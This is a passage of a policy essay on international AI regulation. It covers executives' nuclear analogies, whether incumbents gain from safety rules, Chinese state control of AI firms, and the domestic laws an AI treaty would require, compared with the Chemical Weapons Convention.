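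Better access would not solve everything either. The workshop participants complained that policymakers often understand the models too poorly to write precise rules, and that developers know too little about nuclear operations to foresee how their systems would behave in them. In the Manhattan Project, the army directed the scientists' work, so officers and scientists had to learn something about each other's work.

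### Executives and the nuclear comparison

Companies sometimes want more restraint than governments do, although Kissinger and Allison expected them to give too little weight to national interests, which suggests they would want less. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, after the company resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, and the case was still open in June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

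Executives also use the nuclear comparison. Elon Musk called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to the essay that Minval translated. Amodei recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his employees and has compared himself to Leo Szilard. The technology writer M.G. Siegler adds that Altman has talked about the Manhattan Project, and that Amodei likened selling Nvidia's chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Siegler thinks these comparisons have gone too far, because a nuclear weapon exists only to destroy or to deter.

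The comparison with Szilard draws attention to a difference that Amodei may not have intended to raise. Szilard could only petition the government about how it used the bomb, while Amodei can decide what his company trains. If Amodei thinks the danger is comparable, he can choose to stop, although he would answer that his competitors would carry on without him.

Sceptics suspect that leading companies ask for controls because controls protect them from competition. If audits and safety tests cost every developer $30 million a year, a company with $30 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on them, while one with $60 million would spend half. An agreed slowdown could also preserve the market shares of whichever companies were ahead when it began, which is why David Sacks suspected a cartel.

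A rule that helps an incumbent can still be right. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came out in favour of international limits on them. Critics pointed out that it was well placed to sell the substitutes. The Montreal Protocol of the following year was still a good treaty, and the ozone layer is recovering. Governments can also reduce the advantage that AI rules give large companies by applying the expensive requirements only to the most capable models.

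It is more useful to ask how much a proposal would hurt the person making it. Restrictions on selling chips to China reduce Nvidia's sales, but they hurt Anthropic very little and hold back its Chinese competitors. The North Korea comparison used to support them therefore deserves more suspicion than Amodei's call to slow everyone down, which would also delay his own products. Anthropic's request in June for a government power to block unsafe releases falls in between. It would expose Anthropic to being blocked again, but a statute would also protect it from sudden orders.

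Governments have their own interests in these arrangements. Tom's Hardware quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who fears that officials could use their influence over early access to punish companies that have any conflict with the administration. A foreign government would have to consider whether an American enforcement decision had anything to do with safety.

### Chinese companies and the Chinese state

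Private companies and universities build China's leading models too, but the Chinese government has more control over them. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in public. The Communist Party has committees inside most large companies, and state bodies hold small stakes with special rights in some. A Chinese developer given an order like the one of 12 June would be very unlikely to sue.

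However, a government that controls a company may not know everything the company does. In the mid-1990s, a Chinese state-owned company sold about 5,000 ring magnets, which are centrifuge parts, to a nuclear laboratory in Pakistan. The United States decided in May 1996 not to impose sanctions because it had no evidence that China's leaders had knowingly approved the sale. If China's leaders could miss a nuclear export by a state-owned company, they could also miss an experiment at a private laboratory. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require many AI services offered to the public to pass a security assessment, but they exempt models not offered to the public, which leaves much the same gap as the American review.

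Commercial interests probably distort Chinese policy less than American policy, since no Chinese executive could campaign openly against the leadership's position. But the government itself wants its companies to succeed, and it has let them give away strong models, which helps Chinese technology spread abroad. Americans would therefore doubt whether Beijing wanted to enforce an agreement, while the Chinese would worry that a court case or an election could end American enforcement.

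### What a treaty would require of domestic law

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, proposes in the online magazine Persuasion that the United States first ban the development of superintelligence at home and then seek an agreement in which every member does the same. Members could use sanctions or export controls against a country that refused. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way, but Miotti's ban would cover something that nobody has yet made and that lawyers would struggle to define.

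The definition of "super intelligence" is already a practical problem. Trump's order of 29 September told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and gave the new term the same legal meaning for now, as Arnold & Porter explain. A ban on "super intelligence" under that definition would cover spam filters. The president's science adviser had until late November to propose a new definition, but only Congress can change the statute.

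The table compares the national laws an AI treaty would need with those the chemical treaty requires and with American practice in late 2026.

| What the law must do | Chemical weapons | AI in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Bind private developers | Criminal penalties | A voluntary accord, plus export controls |
| Cover work inside the company | Bans on making and keeping, as well as selling | A voluntary review shortly before release |
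| Make companies report | Yearly declarations | No general federal duty; a California law of 2025 requires some incident reports to the state |
| Admit foreign inspectors | With the owner's consent or a warrant | Nothing comparable |
| Reach activity abroad | Criminal law follows a country's citizens | Export controls reach some foreign users |

A law about AI would have to reach further abroad than the Chemical Weapons Convention does, because an American company can train a model in a data centre in the Gulf. It would also need an exception to competition law if companies were to agree on how fast to develop AI. Congress should pass it, because a new president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders on the first day in office.

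Applying an arms-control treaty to private companies takes time. The US chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Senate approved in April 1997. But Congress did not pass the law that applied it to companies until October 1998, and international inspectors did not enter a private American plant until May 2000.

The 1998 law also let the president refuse any inspection he thought might threaten national security. That exception was tolerable because few chemical plants hold secrets that matter to American defence. The leading AI laboratories do hold such secrets, so if Congress copied the exception into an AI law, a president could use it to keep inspectors out of the places China most wanted them to see.
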